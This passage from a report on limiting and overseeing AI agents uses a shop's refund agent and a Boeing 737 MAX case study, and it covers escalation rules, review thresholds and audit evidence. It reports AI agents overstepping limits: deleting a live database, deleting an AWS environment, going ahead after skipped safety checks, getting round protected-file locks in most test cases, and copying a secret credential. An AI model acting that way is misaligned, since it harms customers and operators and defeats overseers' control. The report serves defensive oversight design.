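The number of people affected can matter even when little money is at stake. An agent that sends one customer the wrong delivery date makes a small mistake, but sending the same message to 10,000 customers could overwhelm the staff who answer the phones. PocketOS ran a single live database for many rental companies, so one command affected all of them and the people waiting to collect their cars.

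Environment means whether the agent is working on a test (staging) system or a live one. Replit, another maker of coding tools, separated the two after its agent deleted a customer's live database. Of the 72 incidents in Wang and colleagues' catalogue that caused harm in real use, 23 involved the wrong target, such as the wrong system, file or recipient, making this the most common cause. Telling an agent to stay in staging won't help much if it is mistaken about where it is, as the PocketOS agent apparently was, if its own account is right on that point. A credential that works only in staging won't work on the live system even if the agent makes that mistake.

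Novelty is the hardest dimension to write down because someone or something has to recognise that a case is new. Microsoft describes one of its own agents, which was instructed to run five safety checks before shutting down a virtual machine. After the third check, the logging service failed. The agent matched the situation to a case in its memory where shutting down had been safe, and went ahead. A limit on novelty is supposed to catch this mistake of treating a new situation as a familiar one.

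An operator can avoid this by defining novelty in terms a computer can check, such as the first payment to a recipient or any change to a tool since a person approved it. Wang and colleagues tested the second definition with a tool whose description changed after approval. Harm followed in 15 of 16 sessions when the approval was tied to the tool's name, and in none of 16 when it was tied to a digital fingerprint of the description, which the system checked at every use.

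After rating an action on all five dimensions, the operator can decide how much freedom to allow. The operator should normally follow the strictest rating, since an action that costs little may still be irreversible. The examples below illustrate this for a coding agent like the one at PocketOS and for the shop's refund agent.

| The agent may act | Coding agent | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | Read logs, change code in staging | Pay a claim under $100 with a new receipt |
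| Alone, with notice to a person | Restart a staging server that others use | Pay a new customer's first claim under $100 |
| Only with a person's approval | Change the structure of the live database | Pay $100 or more, or accept a reused receipt |
| Never | Delete backups, use credentials issued for other work | Raise its own limits |

Notice is useful only while there is still time to act on it, so it suits actions the operator can reverse. With approval, the situation may change between the request and the answer. Engineers at LegalZoom, an online legal services company, therefore have their system reread the data before it applies an approved change. The system rejects the change if the data no longer matches what the agent's proposal assumed. In the stricter version of their process, people also can't approve changes they proposed themselves.

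### Instructions and enforced limits

An operator can write any of these limits as an instruction to the model, or enforce it through permissions or a separate system that blocks the action. The two approaches may look identical in a policy document.

Crane wrote that PocketOS's project configuration contained explicit safety rules, and the confession quoted one against destructive commands unless the user asked for them. That rule, as quoted, concerned commands in git, a tool for managing versions of code, and did not mention storage volumes. But even if the wording had been perfect, nothing would have stopped the agent. Leung and colleagues do not count a written prohibition as a control boundary if the system still has the tools or credentials to take the prohibited action.

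The effect of written instructions depends on the model. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) tested three coding models on tasks that required changing a protected file. Without a written rule, the models got round the protection in 87% to 94% of cases. When the project's instructions prohibited changing protected files, two of the models never did so, while the third still broke the rule in 13 of 100 cases. An operator using one of the first two might have concluded that the instruction was enough, and then switched to a model that didn't always follow it.

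Wang and colleagues found less encouraging results. When they restated the relevant rule in the user's message, in simulations where models had repeatedly caused harm, harm still followed in 67% to 80% of sessions, compared with 85% to 98% without the reminder. A warning that named both the hazard and its consequence, placed where the agent would see it as it worked, was more effective, reducing harm to 1 of 40 sessions for Claude Sonnet 4.6, though the rate for other models was as high as 62%. Telling an agent that a command will erase the live database seems more useful than reminding it again to be careful.

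Wang and colleagues also tested defences drawn from the original incident reports or from vendors' fixes. They then designed variants of the incidents to get round some of these defences. The table adds up their results for all five models.

| Defence | Sessions with harm | Sessions with harm when the incident was adapted to the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions or labels for the model | 26 of 198 | 6 of 15 |
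| Checks on tools, such as approved lists, narrow credentials and spending caps | 26 of 730 | 98 of 352 |
| Tracking where data came from | 0 of 141 | 3 of 62 |
| Confirmation by a simulated user | 0 of 135 | Not tested |

The rows are not directly comparable because the researchers tested each defence on a different set of incidents. Confirmation got its perfect score with a simulated user who approved only what the task had asked for, whereas a real person might approve other actions when tired or in a hurry. GPT-5.6-luna also finished a smaller share of tasks with confirmation (7 of 27) than with no defence (94 of 234).

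The most useful result for someone writing limits is that harm rose from about 4% of sessions to 28% for checks on tools. Those checks often looked for a particular form of action, and the adapted incident achieved the same result in a different way. The shop could make this mistake with its rule on reused receipts. If its system compares only image files, a forger can crop the picture and submit it again. A cap on total refunds would still work because it limits the money leaving the account, however the claim is presented.

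The agent must also be unable to remove or bypass an enforced limit. The protected files in Lim and Neo's study had a technical lock, but the agents often had the means to remove or bypass it. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) lists safeguards that run inside the agent's own process as a common cause of security failures, since anything that subverts the agent can subvert them too. It also lists overly broad, long-lasting credentials, and cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source programs that connect agents to outside tools, 53% of which relied on fixed keys or personal access tokens. Those credentials can often do more than a single task requires, as happened at PocketOS.

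The two kinds of limit let the shop make different promises to stakeholders. If the shop only instructs the agent not to pay claims above $100, it can tell its owners that it gave the instruction, and perhaps how often the agent obeyed in tests. If the payment system blocks larger refunds until a clerk approves them, the shop can say that the agent cannot pay them alone. An auditor could check this by having the agent try. It holds only while the settings stay in place and the agent has no other way to reach the money.

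Even then, the shop has promised only to limit what the agent can do. Software cannot enforce limits that call for judgement. "Pass on any claim where the customer seems distressed", for example, has to remain an instruction to the agent, and the shop should tell customers that the agent usually does this. But operators have little excuse for relying on instructions alone to control deletion, payment and access to credentials.

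### A mostly read-only agent at AWS

The team that runs Kiro, Amazon Web Services' AI coding tool, uses an agent to investigate alarms, and most of the agent's limits are enforced. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026), an August post by a developer on the team, describes an alarm that went off at 2:33 on a Sunday morning. The agent posted a diagnosis in under 14 minutes, with evidence and a recommended next step. The engineer on call read it and decided what to do.

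According to Somarouthu, 96.9% of the agent's tool calls only read information. In AWS accounts, it can take on only roles from an approved read-only list, and a request for administrator access returns an error. The agent may write its findings on a ticket, but only people can resolve the ticket or change its severity. It has also begun drafting code fixes and alarm threshold changes, which a person must review.

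This arrangement is cautious when measured against the five dimensions. The agent works on problems in a live system, often in the middle of the night, but almost all of its actions leave the system unchanged. Letting only humans set a ticket's severity also makes sense, since an agent that could downgrade a ticket might delay the response to a real emergency.

The post is the company's own account, and the agent runs on a product that AWS sells. The 96.9% figure also counts actions without weighing them by consequence. At PocketOS, one deletion among thousands of harmless reads would have left the percentage high. Reading can also do harm. Microsoft's account describes an agent that came across a customer's secret credential while investigating a problem. The agent created two more copies of the credential by quoting it in its findings and saving it to memory with a note never to use it.

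Somarouthu also reports a failure in how the Kiro team's agent learns. When an engineer corrects the agent, the system stores the correction and feeds it into every later session. At one point, the process that captured these corrections accepted whatever text was pending, a fault the team says it has fixed. The agent also drafts playbooks, which are guides to particular kinds of alarm, and engineers review them.

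Read-only access to AWS accounts would not have caught the faulty lessons, because that limit did not cover the agent's memory. A bad lesson could not have let the agent delete anything, but it could have caused wrong diagnoses night after night, with an engineer acting on them. An operator that lets an agent learn from corrections should therefore have a person approve each new lesson, as it would a change to the agent's instructions.

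## Rewriting the rules for passing a decision to a person

The shop's payment system can stop the agent from paying a $240 claim, but a person then has to decide whether to pay it. The escalation rule determines who that person is, what they see and how long the customer waits. After an error, the easiest way to change the rule is to send people more cases. That only helps if reviewers catch what the agent missed, and they tend to catch less as the queue grows.

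### The parts of an escalation rule

A complete escalation rule has five parts, and the shop needs to write down all of them.

| Part | The shop's rule | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A claim of $100 or more, or a reused receipt | The agent decides for itself when to ask |
| Recipient | The refunds clerk on duty, then the shift manager | The claim lands in a shared inbox that nobody owns |
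| Information handed over | The receipt, earlier claims that used it, and the reason for the escalation | The clerk sees a recommendation to pay, and pays |
| Time limit | Four working hours with the clerk, then four with the manager | Honest customers wait for days |
| Default if nobody answers | The claim stays unpaid and the customer gets a phone number to call | The system pays because nobody objected |

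The default should be whichever outcome the operator can more easily undo. The shop should leave the claim unpaid, because it can pay an honest customer on Monday but probably can't recover money from a forger. If a bank's agent suspects that a card is stolen, it should block the card first and have a person review the block afterwards, because blocking a card for a few hours is easier to undo than letting a thief empty the account.

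Operators often neglect the information a person needs to check a decision. A clerk who sees only the agent's recommendation has nothing to check it against. The shop should show the clerk the receipt and any earlier claims that used it, and it could hide the recommendation until the clerk has recorded their own judgment. The clerk also needs the authority to refuse a claim and enough time to review it properly.

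### Choosing the triggers

The most reliable triggers are facts that software can check without relying on the agent's judgement, such as the amount of a refund or whether an action is on a list of irreversible actions the operator wrote in advance. A rule that sent every deletion of a storage volume to a person would have applied at PocketOS, even though the agent apparently thought the deletion was harmless.

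A third trigger is a gap in the policy. Suppose a customer wants a refund on a gift card, but the shop's refund policy doesn't mention gift cards. A language model can easily produce a plausible answer. The shop can expose the gap by requiring the agent to cite the clause that permits each refund and having the payment system escalate any claim without a citation. The agent might still cite a clause that doesn't fit, so a clerk should check a sample.

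A customer's request for a human should also be enough by itself to trigger a handoff. It is easy to detect, and the customer may know something the agent doesn't, such as that a parcel marked as delivered never arrived.

Many operators would also like the agent to escalate when it is unsure, for instance when its stated confidence is below 90%. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2024) found that several language models tended to be overconfident when asked to state their confidence, with most of the figures between 80% and 100%. Newer models may do better, but an operator has to test its own agent to find out.

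To test the agent's reported confidence, the shop could have a clerk check the agent's decisions on 400 past claims for which it reported 95% confidence. If about 20 were wrong, the 95% figure is accurate. If 60 were wrong, the agent is right only 85% of the time at that level, and the shop should read 95% as 85%.

Even a corrected figure is reliable only for claims like those in the sample. Forgers look for whatever the agent accepts, so it may well be most confident about their claims. The shop can use low confidence as another reason to escalate, but high confidence shouldn't exempt a claim from the other triggers.

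### Working out the threshold

Reviewing a decision costs money, so a review should save more than it costs. Let p be the chance that the agent's decision is wrong, L the loss if it is, d the share of errors the reviewer catches, and c the cost of a review. Without a review, the expected loss is p × L. With one, the operator pays c and still loses p × L × (1 − d) on average, because the reviewer misses some errors. The review is worth having when

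c + p × L × (1 − d) < p × L,

which simplifies to

p × L × d > c.

When the agent pays a false refund claim, the loss is roughly the amount of the claim. The formula therefore gives a dollar limit, c ÷ (p × d), above which claims should go to a person.

Suppose a review takes a clerk eight minutes at $30 an hour, so c is $4, and clerks catch 80% of false claims. Before the error, the shop believed the agent got 1% of claims wrong, so the limit was 4 ÷ (0.01 × 0.8), or $500. Then the shop finds that the 60 false claims were among the last 1,200 the agent paid, and raises its estimate of p to 5%. The limit falls to 4 ÷ (0.05 × 0.8), or $100.

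| Situation | p | d | Limit | Expected cost of a $300 claim, no review | Expected cost of a $300 claim, with review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the error | 1% | 0.8 | $500 | $3.00 | $4.60 |
| After the error | 5% | 0.8 | $100 | $15.00 | $7.00 |
| After the error, clerks overloaded | 5% | 0.4 | $200 | $15.00 | $13.00 |

The last row shows a possible next step, in which the lower limit sends the clerks many more claims, they hurry, and their catch rate halves to 0.4. The formula now gives a limit of $200, because a hurried review of a $150 claim costs more than it saves. But the shop is worse off than with careful clerks, because false claims between $100 and $200 go through unreviewed and the clerks miss 60% of those above $200 instead of 20%. An operator that sees its catch rate fall should first check whether another clerk would restore it, and raise the limit only if not.

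An operator therefore has to choose the limit and plan staffing together, because the limit determines how many cases reach a person, the number of cases affects d, and d determines the limit. The shop should estimate how many claims a day each limit would send to its clerks and compare that with how many they can check carefully.

The 5% estimate is also crude. All 60 false claims used the same receipt, so the risk was concentrated in claims with a reused receipt and may have barely changed for the rest. If half of all claims with a reused receipt are false, the limit for that group is 4 ÷ (0.5 × 0.8), or $10. The limit for claims with a new receipt might still be close to the old $500. Until the shop knows which claims are risky, a single limit of $100 will send its clerks many harmless claims.

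The same arithmetic explains why irreversible actions need a person's review even when the agent is very reliable. If a wrong deletion would cost a company $100,000, an engineer's review costs $20, and d is 0.8, the review is worth having when the chance of a mistake is greater than one in 4,000.

A fuller formula would include the clerks' mistakes. If clerks wrongly refuse 2% of honest claims and each refusal costs the shop $20 in lost business, the average review costs about 38 cents more and the limit rises from $100 to about $110. Making honest customers wait has a similar effect. The formula also treats each claim separately, so it doesn't replace a cap on total refunds.

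Chow (1970), in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*, worked out when a machine that reads characters should refuse to classify one. Under Chow's reject rule, the machine refuses when its chance of error exceeds a threshold set by how bad an error is relative to a refusal. In the notation used here, the rule is p × L > c, which is this report's formula for a reviewer who never misses an error. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2018), in *Predict Responsibly*, extended the approach to reviewers who make mistakes, so that a system learns to pass a case to a person when the person is likely to do better.

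### Amazon's outages and its disputed sign-off rule

Amazon changed its rules on human review after outages in its cloud and retail businesses, but the company and the press disagree about what changed. The first outage, in mid-December 2025, affected Cost Explorer, which Amazon Web Services (AWS) customers use to track their spending. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that Kiro, the AWS coding tool, had been involved. As Jacobs recounts the report in *Amazon says AWS AI tools were involved in two outages*, engineers let Kiro make changes without human intervention, and according to four people familiar with the matter, it chose to delete and recreate the service's environment. The 13-hour interruption affected parts of mainland China.

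Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", not AI. It said the event was extremely limited, affecting one service in one of its 39 regions, and that it had received no customer inquiries about it. It also said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual action. It had still added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to production (live) systems.

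Those two accounts are compatible, since Kiro may have chosen to delete the environment while a badly configured role allowed it to. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* noted that Amazon's statement neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted the environment. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told the publication that nobody should have that much access without peer review, whether or not AI was involved.

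Peer review is a sensible answer to that problem, but in its statement Amazon specifies only a trigger (production access) and a recipient (a peer), not whether the peer approves each change or just the access itself. The difference is large because a colleague who approves only an engineer's access may never see a later command that deletes an environment.

The second dispute concerned Amazon's shopping site and app, which failed for nearly six hours in early March 2026, according to Techzine. Customers couldn't check out or see prices. The Financial Times then obtained an email and a briefing note from Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, ahead of a meeting about recent outages. The note described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. According to the newspaper's article, *Amazon holds engineering meeting following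 AI-related outages*, Treadwell added that engineers below senior level needed a more experienced colleague's approval for any change made with AI help.

Other outlets presented this as a new rule. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* reported that Amazon had always reviewed code but had not previously required a separate approval for AI output. Amazon said reports of new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools were false. It also told Rogelberg (2026, *‘Proceed with caution’*) that junior and mid-level engineers did not need senior sign-off for AI-assisted changes.

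| Question | Financial Times reporting | Amazon's answer |
|---|---|---|
| What caused the December outage? | Kiro chose to delete and recreate an environment | User error, through a misconfigured role |
| Did an AI tool disrupt a second AWS system? | Yes, according to employees | The claim of a second event affecting AWS is "entirely false" |
| Did AI contribute to the retail outages? | An internal note listed AI-assisted changes as one factor | One incident involved an AI tool, and none involved AI-written code |
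| Must junior and mid-level engineers get senior sign-off for AI-assisted changes? | Yes, according to Treadwell's note | No |

Amazon also mentions in its statement that the Financial Times corrected some of its initial claims. However, Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database*, cites a CNBC report that someone deleted the reference to AI from the internal document before the meeting. Outsiders can't tell whether the deletion corrected a mistake or removed something embarrassing.

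NDTV, citing internal documents seen by Business Insider, described a 90-day "code safety reset" covering about 335 systems whose failure could directly affect customers. Treadwell wrote that temporary practices would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most important parts of the retail business. One possible explanation for part of the disagreement is that these practices applied to all changes, whether or not engineers used AI to make them. Amazon could then tighten its reviews and still truthfully deny having a new approval rule for AI.

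A rule based on those 335 systems would also have a better trigger than the reported sign-off rule, because how much damage a failure could do is a direct measure of L. Whether an engineer used AI is a much weaker indicator of L, especially in a company where, as Jacobs reports, the goal was for 80% of developers to use AI for coding at least once a week. If most changes involved AI, a rule on AI-assisted changes would send seniors nearly everything their junior colleagues produced, from checkout code to spelling corrections.

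In the one retail incident where Amazon acknowledges that an AI tool played a role, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. If the engineer then wrote the change by hand, it is unclear whether it would have counted as "AI-assisted" under the sign-off rule. Even if it did, a senior engineer could have approved it just as easily if the request didn't include the wiki page and its date. Amazon said it had updated its internal guidance, and acknowledged that its systems had let the engineer's error spread further than it should have.

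Reviewers also need time. Fortune (2026) put Amazon's corporate job cuts at roughly 14,000 in October 2025 and another 16,000 in January 2026. Several engineers told the Financial Times that the cuts had given them more urgent incidents to handle each day, though Amazon disputes that the cuts caused more disruptions. Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, argued that Amazon was removing the people that peer review depends on and then blaming the remaining engineers when something broke. Quinn is a consultant on AWS bills who writes satirically about the company, but the staffing point fits the formula, since fewer reviewers with more to review would mean a lower d.

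By November 2026, the public record showed no general rule at Amazon that a senior engineer must approve AI-assisted work. The 90-day reset would have ended in June if it started in March and ran on schedule. *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* (Bishop, 2026) reported that Amazon revised its guidelines for software engineers in late October to emphasise results for customers over how much AI engineers use. According to *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026), in the memo behind the revision, Amazon asked engineers to use their judgement and document where AI doesn't help. The company called counts of AI usage a deeply flawed measure of productivity but still let managers use them with care. In May, it had scrapped an unofficial leaderboard of AI use after employees reportedly ran agents on pointless tasks to climb it.

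On 11 November AWS released a product whose code no human on the team had written or reviewed. *How we built the agents that built AWS Emulator* (Goldberg, 2026) describes the product, a program that imitates AWS services on a developer's own computer. The first version came from a prompt telling Kiro to write tests, run them against real AWS until they passed, then build an imitation that passed the same tests. Turning that into a finished product took much longer, and Goldberg credits the guardrails the team built around the agents.

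Skipping review there is compatible with requiring peer review for production access. A bug in the emulator might mislead a developer, but the program runs outside the live system, so L is fairly small. The tests also check the emulator against the real AWS, which should reduce p. Amazon's checkout system is a much worse candidate for skipping review. Goldberg's account covers one product, and it comes from the engineer who led the work at a company that sells these tools.

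### When reviewers approve almost everything

Everything so far assumes that a person who receives a case will examine it. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies that required people to oversee government algorithms and concluded that this assumption is mostly wrong. The evidence suggested that people could not perform this oversight reliably, including noticing and overriding an algorithm's bad advice. Green also argued that the policies did harm by giving officials a reason to adopt faulty algorithms and by moving the blame to the person at the end of the process.

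Software developers have similar habits. TechTarget cites a survey of 1,100 developers in which 96% did not trust AI-generated code to be functionally correct, yet only 48% always checked it before committing it (adding it to the project's shared record). SonarSource, which ran the survey, sells code-checking tools. An anonymous Amazon engineer told Nolan that people were becoming so reliant on AI that they had essentially stopped reviewing the code.

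*Claude Code auto mode* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that users of Anthropic's coding agent approved 93% of its permission requests. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) found that new users let the agent run without asking permission in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so some of them had probably switched from approving each step to watching for problems.

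A high approval rate does not prove that nobody is reading the requests. Suppose the shop's clerks review 1,000 claims, of which 50 are false, and never refuse an honest one. Careful clerks who catch 80% of the false claims refuse 40 and approve 96% of all claims. Overloaded clerks who catch only 40% refuse 20 and approve 98%. Catching half as many false claims raises the approval rate by only two percentage points. Without knowing how many requests deserved a refusal, nobody can tell from a 93% approval rate how careful the review was.

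Experiments with known right answers provide better evidence. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images, a simplified version of baggage screening. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. A clerk reading receipts is doing a different job, but if the effect carries over, it complicates the threshold formula. As an agent improves, p falls and errors become rarer in the queue, so reviewers may become less likely to notice each one, which would lower d too.

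One reply to the objection is to escalate fewer cases and choose them better. In *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), Anthropic reported that confining its coding agent to a restricted area of the computer cut permission requests by 84% in internal use, because the agent no longer had to ask before taking actions that could do little damage there. Better triggers also help. If the shop escalates only large claims and reused receipts, a larger share of the claims the clerks see will be false, and Wolfe and colleagues' results suggest that they will then miss a smaller share of the false ones.

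Some reviews will still be hard. David Loker of CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, described to Nolan some AI-generated code that looked valid but relied on false assumptions about the company's system. It might have passed a quick review, but it would have crashed the live database. A reviewer with fewer cases has more time to check such assumptions, but needs to know the system well. Experienced engineers are expensive and already busy. In a 2025 survey by the cloud company Fastly, also cited by Nolan, nearly 30% of senior developers said that fixing AI output took up most of the time it had saved them, compared with 17% of junior developers.

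The other reply is to measure the catch rate instead of assuming it. Airports do this by projecting images of fake weapons onto baggage screeners' X-ray screens. The shop could add 50 forged claims to the clerks' queue over a month, with the payments disabled, and count how many the clerks refuse. If they catch 40, the estimate of d is 0.8. With only 50 test claims, the true figure could plausibly be from about 0.67 to 0.89, which would put the limit between roughly $90 and $120. That range is narrow enough to act on. The forgeries have to vary, or the clerks will learn to recognise them.

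Green wanted agencies to produce evidence that people could do the oversight expected of them before relying on it, and a measured catch rate is evidence of that kind. If the clerks catch only five of the 50 forgeries, d is 0.1 and the formula gives a limit of $800, so nearly all of the review the shop has just introduced costs more than it saves. Lowering the limit again would only lengthen the queue. The shop would do better to have software compare the receipts, or to stop letting the agent pay refunds until the shop has a check that works.

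## Showing that the changes were made and that they work

Suppose the shop's clerks catch most of the planted forgeries, and its payment system now stops reused receipts. The shop knows this, but its customers and owners don't. They need evidence that the shop made the change it described, and separate evidence that the change stops false refunds. Evidence that the change was made takes little effort to gather and can be almost complete, but evidence that it works takes months to gather and always leaves some doubt.

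### A record that someone else can check

A change record lets an outsider compare an operator's account of a new rule with the system itself. It needs the old wording as well as the new, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the agent broke the old rule or, as at the shop, obeyed it. It should also give the date, the reason, an owner who can answer questions, the place where the rule is enforced, the test results and a review date.

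The shop set its $100 limit on the Monday after the error and added the rule on reused receipts two weeks later. The record of the second change might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Rule | Refunds, version 3, replacing version 2 of 2 November 2026 |
| Old wording | "The agent may pay any claim under $100." |
| New wording | "The agent may pay a claim under $100 if no earlier claim used the same receipt. It passes all other claims to the refunds clerk on duty." |
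| In force from | 16 November 2026, 9 a.m. |
| Reason | On 31 October and 1 November the agent paid 60 false claims that all used one forged receipt. Nothing compared receipts between claims. |
| Owner | Head of customer service (name and phone number) |
| Where enforced | The payment system compares the number, date and total on each receipt. The agent cannot change its settings. |
| Tests on 13 November | The 60 original claims: all went to a clerk. The same claims cut to $90: 1 paid, 59 stopped. 20 cropped copies of a receipt already used: all stopped. 20 copies with new receipt numbers: all paid. |
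| Review date | 15 February 2027, or immediately after another false refund of this kind |

The failed tests are the most useful part of the record. The system paid the first $90 claim because the receipt hadn't been used before, and it paid all 20 claims with altered numbers because it treated each as a new receipt. The shop could close both gaps by checking receipt numbers against its sales records, and the review date gives it a deadline. If the record listed only the successes, an auditor would have to find the gaps alone and might then wonder what else the shop had left out.

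An outsider also needs some assurance that nobody has edited the record since it was written. The shop could send its auditor a copy on the day the rule takes effect.

### What to publish and what to hold back

The shop can safely publish the reason for the change, the date, the owner's job title and that a person now reviews large claims and reused receipts. It should not publish the result about altered receipt numbers until it has fixed the problem, because the result would show a forger exactly what to do. The same goes for the list of details the system compares, but an auditor should see both.

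Whether to disclose the $100 limit is harder to decide. A forger who knows it will claim $95, but a patient forger could find it by trial and error anyway. Honest customers benefit from knowing which claims will take longer. If the limit works only while it is secret, the shop needs a better one, such as the cap on total refunds.

Logs contain customers' names and purchases, and they may show how many forgeries each clerk missed. The shop should publish totals and let the auditor see the entries. A regulator investigating the error would need the full logs too, along with the old rules and settings.

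Operators will be tempted to withhold embarrassing facts on the same grounds. Withholding a fact is reasonable if publishing it would help someone repeat the error, expose a person's private information or reveal a supplier's trade secret. Disclosing the 60 false refunds would do none of these, so the shop should disclose them. When the shop withholds information, it can still say what kind of information it is and who has examined it.

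### Kinds of proof, from weakest to strongest

| Proof | What the shop could offer | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement | "We have tightened our refund checks" | Whether anything changed |
| Published rule | The new wording, with a date and an owner | Whether the payment system follows it |
| Replay of the original failure | The 60 false claims, run again on a copy of the system | Whether a different forgery would work |
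| Logs of escalations and refusals | "Clerks received 310 claims this month and refused 24" | Whether the clerks were right, and whether the logs are complete |
| Outside audit | An auditor tries to get a $150 claim past the system and inspects the logs | What happens after the auditor leaves |
| Clean operation | Months of refunds with no errors in a random sample | What a new kind of attack would do |

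An operator could announce a change or publish a new rule without changing the system. A replay is harder to fake, especially if an outsider watches. As a control, the shop should first run the 60 claims under the old rule, which should pay all of them. If it doesn't, the test copy differs from the real system in an important way, and the new rule's success on that copy is little evidence that it works in the real one.

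A replay should also include variations on the original error, such as the shop's altered receipt numbers or the incidents that Wang and colleagues adapted to get round their defences.

An auditor can determine whether a hard limit has held by checking every relevant record rather than a sample. For example, the auditor can take every refund of $100 or more from the shop's bank statements and look for the clerk's approval. A single refund without approval shows that the limit failed. Bank statements are better for this than the agent's log because the agent can't write to them.

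Refusal counts, like approval rates, mean little without the planted forgeries. An auditor can also plant forgeries without warning the shop's managers. If an operator volunteers for outside monitoring, the monitoring itself may also affect trust, apart from what the auditor finds.

Clean operation comes last because it tests the agent, the limits and the clerks together on real claims. Only decisions that someone has verified afterwards count towards it. An absence of complaints doesn't count, since nobody complained during the lost weekend either, because the forger was being paid.

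### How many clean decisions are enough

Suppose a clerk checks n refunds, chosen at random, and finds no errors. If the true error rate is p, the probability of that result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, so the bound is roughly 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this rule to surgeons, who may otherwise read too much into a short run of operations without complications. The paper gives the rule for samples of more than 30.

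To show an error rate below 1%, the shop therefore needs about 300 checked decisions with no errors. To show a rate below 0.1%, it needs about 3,000. If the clerk finds one error, the shop needs about 474 checked decisions to show a rate below 1%, and if the clerk finds two, it needs about 630.

At $4 a check, 300 checks cost $1,200 and 3,000 cost $12,000. Time may matter more than money. If the shop checks 20 refunds a week, 300 checks will take 15 weeks and 3,000 will take nearly three years.

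These figures hold only if the checker never misses a false claim. If clerks catch only 80% of false claims, 300 clean checks show only that the rate of false claims they would catch is below 1%. To show that the rate of all false claims is below 1%, the shop needs 375 clean checks (300 ÷ 0.8).

The bound is also a ceiling, so the true rate may be far lower. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several such bounds can overstate the risk even more. Suppose the shop has 300 clean checks for each of three equally common types of claim. Each type has a ceiling of 1%, so averaging the three ceilings gives 1% overall. Pooling all 900 clean checks instead gives an overall ceiling of about 0.33%.

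An operator can cheat with this arithmetic, perhaps without meaning to, by discarding every sample that contains an error and starting again. An agent with a true error rate of 1% will pass 300 checks cleanly about one time in 20, so an operator who keeps starting again will eventually get a clean sample. Starting again is fair only if the operator has changed the system, and then it is necessary, because checks on the old version may not apply to the new one. A new model or a rewritten instruction can also make a new sample necessary.

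The rule also requires the checked decisions to be independent and representative of the decisions to come. A forger who adapts breaks both assumptions. The 60 false refunds exploited one weakness, so they were not independent, and a forger's next claims may look nothing like past ones. The shop could have checked 300 refunds in October, found no errors and correctly put October's error rate below 1%, and it would still have lost the money on the last day of the month.

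Random checks can still alert the shop to false refunds. If 5% of a week's refunds are false, a sample of 20 has a 64% chance of including at least one. But to get evidence about future attacks, the shop has to pay someone to attack it and report those results separately from the error rate on ordinary claims. The same caution applies when an operator uses a clean record to justify restoring an agent's authority.

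### Three limits on the Boeing 737 MAX

The best-documented case of an operator and its regulators limiting an automated system after a disaster involves the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), part of the flight-control software on Boeing's 737 MAX. MCAS followed fixed rules and did not learn, so engineers could list its inputs and work out its response to each. They can't do this for an agent built on a language model, so the MAX case shows what thorough proof looks like for a system that is easier to check.

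The MAX has larger engines than the earlier 737, mounted higher and further forward. In some unusual manoeuvres, these engines made the pilot's control column feel lighter than the regulations allow. MCAS compensated by moving the horizontal stabiliser, part of the tail, to push the nose down when the wings met the air at too steep an angle (a high angle of attack).

On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia, killing 189 people. A faulty sensor had given a high angle reading, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Boeing 737 Max to Fly Again, Clouded by Certification Concerns*, Boeing had not advised airlines to train pilots on MCAS or on how to override it.

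Nine days later the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered crews to follow a revised emergency procedure, which it meant as an interim measure. The software stayed the same, so pilots had to catch the system's errors in time. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed, killing 157 people, and the FAA grounded the MAX three days later.

The summary that the FAA (2020) published when it lifted the grounding, 20 months later, describes three main limits on MCAS.

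| | Original MCAS | Revised MCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | One faulty sensor could trigger it | It compares two sensors, and shuts off for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time |
| Repetition | It could act again five seconds after the pilot released the trim switch | It can act once per high-angle event |
| Authority | It moved the stabiliser by a fixed amount each time, wherever the stabiliser already was | It stops while the pilot can still control the aircraft's pitch with the column alone |

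The sensor comparison addresses the cause of the repeated commands. The other two limits reduce the damage if MCAS acts wrongly for some other reason, much as a cap on total refunds limits the shop's losses from a forgery nobody expected.

### How the regulators checked

The FAA made every finding on whether the new MCAS met its regulations, and spent more than 60,000 hours on the review. Only about 50 of those hours were its own flight and simulator tests. It also analysed more than 4,000 hours of Boeing's tests, so most of the test data came from the company.

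Boeing had already misled the FAA by assuring it that MCAS could activate only in an extreme manoeuvre, and it maintained this claim after an employee realised it was wrong (Tatel, 2023, *Flyers Rights Education Fund, Inc., and Paul Hudson v. Federal Aviation Administration*). In trust-repair terms, this was an integrity violation as well as a competence violation, so checks by other people become more important.

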